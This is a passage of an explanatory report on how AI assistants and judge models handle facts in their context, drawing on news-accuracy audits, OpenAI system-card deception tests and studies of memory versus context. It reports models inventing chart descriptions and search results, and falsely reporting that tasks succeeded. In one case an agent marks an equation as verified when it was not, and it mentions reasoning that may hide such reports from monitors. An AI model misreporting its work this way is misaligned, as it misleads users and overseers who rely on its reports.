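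The results for direct quotations are the closest to a rate of context failures, because a quotation should match its source word for word. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant issues with quotation accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot. In an answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed three quotations to named sources. Two appear to be invented. The third changed most of a union leader's words, turning "savage pay cuts" into "drastic pay reductions", but kept her figure of £8,000.

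Twelve per cent of 1,053 is about 126 answers, or nearly 5% of all the answers the journalists rated. This roughly estimates how often one kind of context failure occurs, but some of the 126 may have other causes. For instance, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war" and gave no source. Trudeau had called the tariffs "a very stupid thing to do", and the EBU's Canadian reviewer suspected that the error came from news outlets that shortened his remark.

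An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, has a more useful denominator because it looked separately at answers that cited BBC content. Almost a fifth of those answers introduced factual errors, according to the German broadcaster DW. This suggests that assistants often get facts wrong even when they have found a reliable source, though some of the errors may have been in sentences that didn't rely on the BBC.

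The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions broadcasters added on local issues. The EBU's reviewers complained that the assistants offered explanations when they should have said that nobody knew yet. Reviewers found significant issues other than sourcing in 47% of answers to the question about the Myanmar earthquake, where reports of the death toll kept changing, compared with 9% for the question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

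### Audits of products that keep changing

Audits reveal errors that a laboratory test with one clean document and one correct answer would miss. For example, when asked whether Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as news. The link it gave for the programme led to a video from *The Telegraph*.

In studies of products in use, researchers can't vary one thing at a time. The BBC rated answers in both rounds of research, and the share with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 answers in December 2024 to 37% of 237 about six months later. That drop is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. The first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants, and the second used free versions of all four. The EBU lists GPT-4o as the model behind ChatGPT in both rounds, and gives no model for Copilot or Perplexity in either. Differences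 in the models, search software, questions or web pages could each explain part of the improvement.

Accuracy improved less clearly. Significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, a drop within the margin of error of about seven points for samples of this size.

The broadcasters also began each question with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. This request may have encouraged assistants to attribute claims to a broadcaster that had published nothing relevant, as Perplexity did with the Georgian site. Public broadcasters have an interest in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and their own staff rated the answers.

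The audit's rates describe products from mid-2025 and are a poor guide to what people who use chatbots for news see now. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the audit's 45% figure in July 2026. By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% in 2025. DW's project page, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, says the EBU and its members are looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

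### Questions about images that never arrived

Sometimes the material never reaches the model because a user forgets to attach a file or an upload fails. OpenAI tested this by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

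The cause is certain here because no search took place and the context contained no chart. Every description of the chart is a fabrication under this report's definitions.

The table shows OpenAI's results on this test and three related ones, all for models with reasoning on. The company calls these *deception rates*. It defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, so the term doesn't require an intention to mislead.

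| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing images, strict answer format | 87% (all prompts) | 9% (all prompts) | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing images, lenient answer format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool that only returns errors | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real or representative ChatGPT traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

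Training that closely resembled the test explains GPT-5's low rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the model on requests with important content removed and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the model would notice other kinds of missing material.

The improvement also didn't last. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of the questions with a strict format, slightly more than o3's overall rate. OpenAI found that instructions such as "Only output an integer" were partly responsible, because the model prioritized the format over reporting that it had no image. Mandatory fields in extraction tests have a similar effect.

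The format can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-5.1 received the same strict instructions and answered 34.3% of the questions, almost the same rate as without them. With a lenient format, GPT-5.2 still answered 54%, 20 points more than GPT-5.1.

The rise from GPT-5's 9% to GPT-5.1's 34% is less certain, because OpenAI seems to have changed what it counted. In August it reported the share of replies that a grader classified as deceptive, and in December the share in which the model attempted an answer. A reply that admits the image is missing and then offers a guess might count only under the December measure. This doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, because both results come from the December document.

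OpenAI made these prompts difficult on purpose, so the rates don't measure how often users receive invented descriptions. A developer can prevent the simplest cases without a better model by having the software check that a file has arrived before it sends the question.

### What a tool or test returned

When a software agent's search fails, the error message becomes part of its context, so a reply that describes search results contradicts that context. OpenAI tested this by asking models questions that required browsing while every call to the browsing tool returned an error. The deception rate fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5, and was near 9% for the next two models.

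GPT-5.2 therefore handled a broken tool much better than a missing image. An error message may be easier to act on than a missing image because it signals that something has gone wrong. But GPT-5 did about equally well on both tests, so training could matter more than the message.

The coding test gives agents tasks they can't complete, for example because they lack network access. GPT-5.2's rate of 25.6% probably overstates the problem. In some tasks, the instructions didn't match the code the agent received, and GPT-5.2 tried to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI regards this as arguably benign, because the model was making a real attempt rather than falsely reporting success.

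Rates on ordinary traffic are much lower. In a large sample of ChatGPT conversations from before GPT-5.2's release, OpenAI's automated monitors flagged 1.6% of ChatGPT's replies. The total includes false statements about which tools the model ran and what they returned, but also invented facts and citations, overconfident answers and claims to be working in the background. OpenAI doesn't break it down, so misreported tool results are an unknown share of the 1.6%, and the monitors may have missed others.

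OpenAI changed its method for later models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes taking conversations with the previous model, removing personal details, having the new model write its own final reply and labelling the result automatically. When OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5, some kinds of deception were more common than with GPT-5.4 and others were less common. Invented facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details caused false alarms. For example, a reply that correctly uses a name or date could look like a fabrication if that detail has been removed from the conversation.

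In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, updated a research draft to present an equation as computed and verified when it wasn't, according to the news site Forkast's account of OpenAI's system card. Anyone reading only the draft would have had no reason to doubt the claim, and would have had to check the record of what the agent ran to catch the error.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. The flags also cover behaviour other than false reports, so the count doesn't show how often Astra misstates a result.

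According to the same document, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's 1.6% rate for GPT-5.2 came from monitors that read the model's written reasoning, where a model may note that a test failed before reporting that it passed. If OpenAI measured Astra the same way, a lower rate could mean either fewer false reports or fewer that the monitors can detect.

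## Comparisons of small and large models

GPT-5.2 and Astra differ in training and probably in size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Families of open models allow a better test because developers often train several sizes in much the same way. There is evidence that larger models follow their context more often, perhaps because they read better, but also that they follow it less often, perhaps because they have learned more facts that can contradict it.

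### Memorised answers in 31 models

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for Poland's capital. They did the same for 248 countries, pairing each with every other country's capital. Larger models gave the memorised answer, such as "Warsaw", more often. This preference appeared first for countries that were common in the training data, then spread to rarer ones with increasing model size. The largest model tested had only 2.8 billion parameters.

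In *Memory vs. Context* (September 2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the experiment on 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 (Alibaba) and Ministral 3 (Mistral) families. They also added five other kinds of fact, such as the sport an athlete plays.

A *rank correlation* measures how consistently the share of memorised answers rises or falls with model size. It is +1 if the share always rises, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend. Across all models and kinds of fact, the correlation was +0.53, so larger models tended to rely more on memory.

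The 31 models provide less evidence than 31 separate models would, because many are the same model before and after further training. The trend also varies between model families. The average correlation was +0.85 for the Qwen3 models before further training, +0.50 for Pythia and +0.20 for GPT-2. Ministral 3 came in only three sizes, too few to establish a trend.

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further to follow instructions or to reason, a stage called *post-training*. Post-training made the Qwen3 models 12.7 points less likely, on average, to give the memorised answer. The instruction-following versions of Ministral 3 became 20.9 points more likely to give it, and the reasoning versions became 5.0 points less likely.

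The wording of the question had an even larger effect. After the false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer format. When the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the equivalent for another country, it gave the memorised capital 95% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2% to 95%. A researcher who used only the first format would have concluded that these two large models almost never give the memorised answer.

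Wording mattered more in larger Pythia models. The gap between the wordings that produced the most and fewest memorised answers grew from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest. This is probably because smaller models know fewer of the facts, and no wording can draw out a fact that a model doesn't know.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text, without the formatting that chat products use, and cut replies off after ten tokens. This kept the comparison even, but the results may not apply to everyday use, where post-trained models normally receive formatted conversations and reasoning models write much more before answering.

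### Facts that a small model never learned

A model can repeat a memorised fact over a false statement in its prompt only if it learned that fact, and small models learn fewer facts. Without a false statement in the prompt, the smallest Pythia model answered 13% of the questions correctly and the largest answered 53%. If adding a false statement left half of each model's correct answers unchanged, the small model would still give the memorised answer to about 7% of the questions and the large one to about 27%. The large model would seem four times as likely to ignore its context, even though both models ignored it equally often on the facts they had learned.

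The confound is clearest for book authors. GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the authors without help, so their failure to give memorised answers is not evidence of how well they follow a document.

Capitals and official languages are a fairer test because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew at least 85% of them. The correlations with size for these two kinds of fact were +0.48 and +0.43, compared with +0.77 to +0.81 for the other four. The trend remains, but missing knowledge probably explains a good part of it.

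In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested each model only on questions it could already answer. They phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, from appeals to a reference book to "My brother believes". After each statement, the model had to answer two yes-or-no questions, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is.

The main analysis covered 16 models from three families, the largest with about 30 billion parameters. Larger models followed the false statements less often in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, but the post-trained Qwen3 models followed them at a high rate whatever their size. Missing knowledge alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of size.

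A model that answered at random would pass both yes-or-no questions in the filter for known facts a quarter of the time, so some of the facts that passed for the smallest models were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to override. A second bias works in the opposite direction, because the facts that a small model has actually learned tend to be famous, and Jeripity Venkata found that famous facts are harder to override.

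The wording of a claim also tended to make more difference in larger models. This could be an improvement, since a claim from someone's brother deserves less trust than one from a reference book.

Training can affect how often a model follows its context far more than size does. In *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), Shi, Han and colleagues gave models passages in which Longpre and colleagues had replaced the answer with another name. LLaMA gave the replacement name 11.7% of the time at 13 billion parameters and 9.6% at 30 billion. FLAN-T5, which Google had trained to follow instructions, gave it 71.4% of the time at 3 billion and 73.0% at 11 billion. FLAN-T5's training included the original versions of these questions, which may account for part of its higher rate.

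### Ordinary documents and false lists

Most documents don't contradict what a model knows, and larger models usually report the contents of such documents more faithfully. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found mean faithfulness scores of 0.81 for models above 70 billion parameters, 0.76 for those between 20 and 70 billion, and 0.61 for those below 20 billion. Scores in the smallest group ranged from 0.20 for Smollm2 1.7B to 0.81 for Microsoft's Phi-4, which matched the average of the largest group. Size is therefore at best a rough guide to faithfulness, and in Roig's tests a model's family predicted fabrication better than its size did.

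Kochelka and colleagues asked models to turn lists of facts into sentences, and their results are harder to reconcile with the idea that larger models resist false information. They also asked each model to classify the lists as true, false or fictional. The small models were right 33% to 36% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing, and the two largest were right 52% to 54% of the time.

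The largest models recognised false lists more often than smaller models did, but this made little difference to what they wrote. Their sentences scored 4.94 out of 5 for faithfulness to true lists and 4.92 for false ones, compared with 3.80 and 3.73 for the small models. The largest models' scores were so close to the maximum that these averages can't show small differences in reliability, but there is no sign in them that disbelief becomes a problem as models get larger.

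The small models' low scores mostly reflect trouble with Upper Sorbian, in which they averaged 1.43 and the largest models averaged 4.85. In English, the small models averaged 4.70 and the largest 4.97.

Rewriting a list is also closer to copying than to answering a question, and *Task Matters* found that conflicts hardly affected copying. A larger model may have learned the correct date and still write down a wrong one when the task is only to reproduce what it was given.

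### Compressors that replace surprising facts

*When Less is More* (2026) found a case in which larger models preserve a text less faithfully. The models were trained as *compressors*, which turn a passage into a much shorter series of number lists. A second model, the decoder, then tries to reconstruct the passage from those lists. At 64-fold compression, each list represents 64 tokens.

To test whether compression preserved surprising facts, the researchers used passages that contradict common knowledge, such as one in which Einstein was born in France. They asked about the altered fact, offering the passage's answer alongside more familiar ones. The table gives the share of questions answered according to the passage, for compressors built from Meta's Llama 3.2 models.

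| Compressor size | 4-fold | 16-fold | 64-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 3B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 11B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 90B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

At 64-fold compression, the 90B compressor scored 0.53 and the 3B compressor 0.62, although the 90B model's reconstructions shared more wording with the originals. In the paper's example of this kind of error, a white strawberry becomes a red one, which barely affects a measure of shared words but leads to a wrong answer about its colour.

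Smaller compressors weren't always better, since the 1B model also scored 0.53 at 64-fold compression. The Qwen compressors showed a similar pattern, with the 4B model scoring 0.62 and the 0.6B and 32B models both scoring 0.52. The 32B compressor still did worse than the 4B one when paired with an equally large decoder, so a weak decoder is unlikely to explain its lower score.

These results don't apply to ordinary prompting, so they aren't evidence that a 90B model would misread the word "white" in a normal prompt. A model answering questions about a contract has the contract's words in its context and can use them at every step. The decoder in this study has only the compressed numbers, so when they don't show whether the strawberry was white, it has to choose something plausible.

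The results matter to anyone who uses trained compressors to save memory. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, answers based on the uncompressed text scored 33 out of 100. After only 4-fold compression, the score fell to 24 with a 0.6B compressor and 15 with a 32B one.

### Where memory and context meet inside a model

Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, small components that pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how this happens when a prompt names the wrong capital. They describe three stages:

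1. Early layers add information about the words in the prompt, such as what the model knows about Poland.
2. Attention heads carry the question to the last token, where the model will produce its answer.
3. In later layers, *memory heads* bring in the learned answer, "Warsaw", and *context heads* bring in the prompt's answer, "London". The conflict arises when the model combines the two.

The researchers tested this account by switching off selected heads in eight models of up to 13 billion parameters. Switching off context heads raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off memory heads raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

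Yu and colleagues had earlier produced a similar effect by changing one of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B. When they reversed the head's contribution by multiplying its output by −0.7, the model gave the prompt's answer 88% of the time. Getting the model to give the memorised answer was harder.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked after every layer which of the two answers the model would favour if it stopped there. In all the model families they tested, a clear preference emerged only in the second half of the layers.

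Some heads act as a "memory head" with one prompt and a "context head" with another. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off heads one at a time in Google's Gemma 2B. When the prompt's false claim was a single sentence, switching off any of four influential heads made the false answer more likely, by 11 to 18 percentage points. When a coherent passage supported the claim, switching off two of the same heads made the false answer less likely, by 13 and 17 points, so with that prompt they had been supporting it.

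Intervening on more heads can also be less effective. With coherent passages, intervening on the most useful head raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14. A head's effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so a developer can't fix the problem by finding the memory heads once and removing them.

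None of these experiments shows why model size matters. Du, Wastl and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room to store facts and therefore hold them more strongly. That would fit with memory heads supplying a stronger signal in the later layers, but nobody has tested this link directly in large models.

### Subtracting what the model remembers

*Contrastive decoding* reduces the influence of memory without retraining the model or identifying any heads. Shi and colleagues ran the same model twice at each step, once with the passage and once without it, and favoured the tokens that the passage had made more likely. Each token receives the weight

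(probability with the passage)^(1 + *α*) ÷ (probability without the passage)^*α*

where *α* is the strength of the correction. At a strength of 0, the model behaves normally.

Suppose a passage names London as the capital of Poland, but the model still slightly prefers Warsaw. At a strength of 1, the weights are:

| Answer | With the passage | Without it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.4² ÷ 0.01 = 16 |
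| Warsaw | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6² ÷ 0.9 = 0.4 |

London gets 16 ÷ 16.4, or about 98%, of their combined weight, and 84% at a strength of 0.5. London ranks higher because the passage made it 40 times as likely, whereas the model would have produced Warsaw even without the passage.

On the passages with replaced names, this raised LLaMA 30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. Shi and colleagues report that the gains grew with model size, which they take as a sign that larger models rely more on memory. But their results for the largest models are mixed. From 13B to 30B, the gain rose from 25.0 to 28.1 points for LLaMA but fell from 18.1 to 14.3 for OPT, a model family from Meta.

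The method can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose a passage correctly states that Warsaw, on the river Vistula, is the capital. The model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.97 with the passage and 0.9 without it, and gives Vistula 0.02 with the passage and 0.0001 without it. The correction penalises Warsaw because its probability was already high without the passage. At a strength of 1, Warsaw's weight is about 1 and Vistula's is 4, so the model would probably name the river.

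Lee and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B who plays a character in a film. The model correctly answered "Rashida Jones" with normal decoding but gave the character's name with contrastive decoding. Across six models, contrastive decoding raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted common knowledge but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages.

Their own version makes two comparisons, one with an unrelated passage and one with an instruction to ignore the passage. It gained 7.2 points on the contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but took about three times as long as normal decoding. Both versions need access to the model's token probabilities and make the model follow a false passage as readily as a true one.

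### Why size helps and hurts

The same experiments show most clearly how the two effects of size combine, because they tested four Qwen3 models both on passages that agree with common knowledge and on passages that contradict it. Scores are out of 100, and the last column uses Shi and colleagues' method.

| Model | Ordinary passages | Contradicting passages | Contradicting, contrastive decoding |
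|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.5 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.4 | 61.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.8 | 64.6 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.0 | 63.4 | 72.3 |

The score rose by 11.5 points from the smallest model to the largest on ordinary passages, but by only 2.7 points on contradicting ones. The largest improvement was 20 points, on a set of ordinary questions that require facts from two paragraphs scattered among others. Larger models therefore seem better at finding and combining facts, though some of the improvement may come from their already knowing the answers.

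When contrastive decoding reduced the influence of memory, the largest model scored 9 points higher than the smallest on contradicting passages. This suggests that the larger models could also read those passages better, but that their stronger memories otherwise cancelled most of the benefit. The evidence comes from one model family, and the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B on contradicting passages, so it is uncertain exactly how far the two effects offset each other.

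For most documents, the larger model in a family is the safer choice. It is more likely to find clause 12 in the bakery's contract and to combine it with a later amendment. In the recent tests of position, the smallest model also had the largest gap. Size helps much less when the contract has an unusual term, such as 45 days to pay where 30 is common. A test to choose between two sizes should include documents with unusual values and more than one wording of the question.

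The trend in small open models can't be extended to the current frontier. The largest model in these prompting comparisons of memory and context had 122 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 35 billion. Two leading commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, followed a single false sentence at least 98% of the time in Jeripity Venkata's simplest test. They should have rejected it often if reliance on memory simply kept rising with size, so how developers train a model can outweigh the effect of size on its memories.

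## Models as graders and checkers of other models

A company that uses a model to answer questions about contracts may use a second model to check the answers, because people can't read them all. Researchers also use models to score benchmarks, and developers train new models on grades given by existing ones. The checking model can also contradict or ignore the facts in its own context.

Ordinary tests rarely reveal whether a judge model is following its instructions or its training. Most grading criteria match what models learn in training, as *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) points out, so either could lead to a good verdict. Researchers therefore also test judges with information that deliberately contradicts what the judges learned in training.

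### Grading against a surprising reference

In the simplest kind of check, the judge compares an answer with a reference answer. If the reference is "45 days" and the model under test answers "45 days", the judge should mark it correct, even though 30 days is more common. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges do this:

1. They took questions with known answers from four existing sets, covering general knowledge, science and recent facts.
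2. They replaced each reference with a false one. A *random swap* used another answer of the same type, so that the University of California had 126 campuses instead of 10. A *plausible swap* used a believable error written by GPT-5, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers, not volcanoes.
3. They wrote two full-sentence answers to each question, one matching the true reference and one matching the false reference.
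4. Thirteen judges graded both answers against each reference. Guessing would score 50%.

The table shows the results for science questions with random swaps. The last two columns break down the score with the false reference.

| Judge | True reference | False reference | Accepted the matching answer | Rejected the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
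| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 25.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 18.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 23.3% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
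| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell to chance accuracy because it rejected most answers of both kinds. It rejected true answers because they didn't match the reference, and answers that matched the reference because they were false.

GPT-4o lost 8 to 22 points on plausible swaps, depending on the question set, compared with 27 to 49 points on random swaps. The plausible swaps are a better guide to how models handle real surprises, because random swaps can be so absurd that a person might suspect a typing error.

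Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in strong judges, but GPT-5, the newest model they tested, is a clear exception. It lost at most 2.8 points on any set with either kind of swap.

Larger models weren't reliably better. On the science questions, the loss grew from 42 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 58 for the 72B version, but shrank from 48 to 41 between the smaller and larger versions of Llama 3.1. Reasoning models did better overall, although the two 4B models in the table had similar scores but made opposite errors. The ordinary version rejected most answers that matched the false reference. The reasoning version accepted nearly all of those, but also accepted 76% of the true answers that contradicted the reference. A model that made the second error when checking a contract would accept "30 days" when the contract allows 45.

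Prompting only partly helped GPT-4o. Telling it to rely only on the reference cut its loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34, while worked examples made no difference. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points with random swaps but reduced it from 22 to 18 with plausible ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model went against the reference. In one, both the reference and the answer named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, but the model marked the answer wrong, reasoning that the enemy should be Shere Khan.

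A control experiment supports the idea that parametric knowledge causes the errors. The researchers took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and gave it its own wrong answer as the reference. The judges then graded almost as accurately as with the true reference, so a false reference does little harm when it agrees with the judge. The control isn't perfectly matched to the random swaps, because a model's own mistakes are usually more plausible. But accuracy also fell more when the false reference named a famous person, and less for facts that change quickly, as you would expect if strong memories were responsible.

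*Task Matters* found the same behaviour on a small scale. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90. One question asked whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The passage recommended motor oil and the model under test repeated this faithfully, but GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. The researchers suggest that stronger models may be worse judges, because GPT-5.2 lost so much accuracy when answering questions under conflict. However, they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and GPT-5's grading results suggest the opposite.

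### A good average with the errors in one place

Suppose a company uses GPT-4o to grade 10,000 answers, and 5% of the references are as surprising as the random swaps on science questions. At the rates in the table, the judge makes about 394 errors:

| References | Number | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 1.5% | 143 |
| Surprising | 500 | 50.2% | 251 |
| All | 10,000 | 3.9% | 394 |

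With GPT-4o as the judge, the company would see 96% accuracy, but 64% of the errors would fall on the 5% of items with surprising references. GPT-5 would make about 252 errors, only 9% of them on those items. However, it would make more errors than GPT-4o on ordinary references (228 compared with 143), so a company that tested both judges only on ordinary references would choose GPT-4o, which makes more errors overall.

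The result also depends on which answers the judge grades. Half of the answers in the study matched the reference. If the company's system reported all 500 surprising references correctly, GPT-4o would reject about 430 of its answers. A developer who trusted those verdicts might replace a faithful system with one that gives more conventional answers.

People often use checks to catch surprising values. A bakery owner can guess that a contract allows 30 days to pay, and needs help only when it allows a different period, such as 45 days.

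### Invented answers and correct refusals

A judge may also have to decide whether a model should have answered at all. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built ContextualJudgeBench to test this and other judgements that depend on a supplied text. The judge has to pick the better response in each of 2,000 pairs. The researchers ran every pair twice, once in each order, and counted a success only if the judge was right both times, so guessing would score 25%.

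The best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. That figure understates how well judges checked evidence, because a quarter of the pairs tested whether the judge preferred the more concise of two good responses, and o1 scored only 15% and 27% on those. The table covers the pairs about refusals and faithfulness.

| Judge | Answer better than refusal | Refusal better than invention | Faithful answer | Faithful summary |
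|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| o3-mini | 95.2% | 34.4% | 76.4% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% | 72.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 50.8% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 93.6% | 20.4% | 83.2% | 70.4% |

o1 nearly always preferred the response that gave the answer when the passage contained it, but when the passage didn't, o1 reliably preferred a correct refusal to an invented answer in fewer than half of the pairs. A developer who trains a model on such verdicts would reward fabrication, which Roig and others measured at high rates.

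MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained to detect unsupported claims, did about as well as o1 on faithful answers and better on summaries. It was the worst of the five at recognising correct refusals, probably because a refusal contains no claim to check. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores may not apply to current judges.

A judge model can miss a made-up claim even when it sees all the evidence. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) added one of four invented promises to each of 50 replies from a simulated customer-support agent, then asked Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model, to check every step. The judge caught nine of the 50. It flagged one of the promises every time, but flagged the other three only once in 42 replies. A test that used only the promise it always caught would have made the judge look perfect.

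### Evidence missed in long records

Checkers now also review AI agents, whose records can run to hundreds of steps. These checkers, like other models, do worse with long contexts. Xu and colleagues found that most of the strong judges became less accurate as the context grew, although the longest contexts tested had only about 11,000 tokens.

Longer agent records contain more plausible wrong answers. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked seven models to find the step that caused an agent to fail, and their average accuracy fell as the records got longer. A failed run contained 7.6 errors on average, but only one was critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. A checker that finds an error therefore still has to work out whether it mattered, which may depend on something that happened 50 steps later.

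*AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that, in the longest quarter of its records, models' accuracy at finding the first error dropped more than their accuracy at judging individual steps. The models tended to overlook errors that were small or hidden in long text. Frontier models generally declined less than small open ones. Gemini did much worse on long records without its reasoning mode but stayed fairly stable with it.

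A checker can find some errors only by comparing distant parts of a record. Zhang, Wang and Lei studied a coffee brand's ordering assistant in *Catching One in Five* (2026). In one test, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then asks to confirm the order anyway. The assistant's reply could look fine to a judge that doesn't compare the allergy with the cart.

The assistant's automatic quality gate caught two of nine recurring problems that reviewers found in one batch of conversations, and none of the 23 defects in another. In a later set of 220 conversations, however, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with order confirmation or the cart. The scoring form had only three categories, so 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice", and the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Most of the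 misses therefore weren't failures to read the conversations, and the paper's title figure describes the company's software more than the model's ability.

### A false or incomplete record

Judges can also accept a false source too easily, although they appeared stubborn in the reference-grading study. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using RFCs, the numbered documents that define the internet's technical standards. When a new RFC replaces an old one, the publisher records the change in an index. For 48 of these replacements, the researchers wrote answers that cited the old RFC as if it were still current.

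The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, with any direct statement of the replacement removed. In some versions they also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the entries in that record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Record lists the old one as in force | Record labelled an unverified note | Warning that the record is incomplete |
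|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with no record, although the documents in its context were the same. The judges passed most of the missed answers without comment. Replacing "in force" with "no replacement recorded" barely helped, even though the new wording is true.

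With a complete record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a short program that looked up the document's number would have done the same. A judge is worth using here only if it catches errors that the record doesn't cover, and in those cases the record misled it.

GPT-4o rejected a false reference about science, while these judges accepted a false line about internet standards. One likely reason is that models remember school science better than they remember which RFC is current, which fits Jeripity Venkata's finding about popular subjects. Memory may not be the whole explanation, because the judges also differ in age and models may give more weight to a record than to a single answer.

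The warnings in the last two columns worked for three of the four judges, but they could also cause false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported eight of them as replaced when it had only the texts, none when it had the record, and eight again when warned that the record was incomplete. The warning seems to have made it ignore the record rather than weigh it against the texts. Some of these false alarms are debatable, because the update had introduced a new version of the same protocol.

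The researchers also gave the judges an explicit way to report that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, and the other three judges used it at most three times each. The study is small and covers one kind of document, so the exact counts matter less than the direction of the results. That direction was the same for all four judges and for a second, overlapping selection of deleted entries.

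### Several readings and the same mistakes

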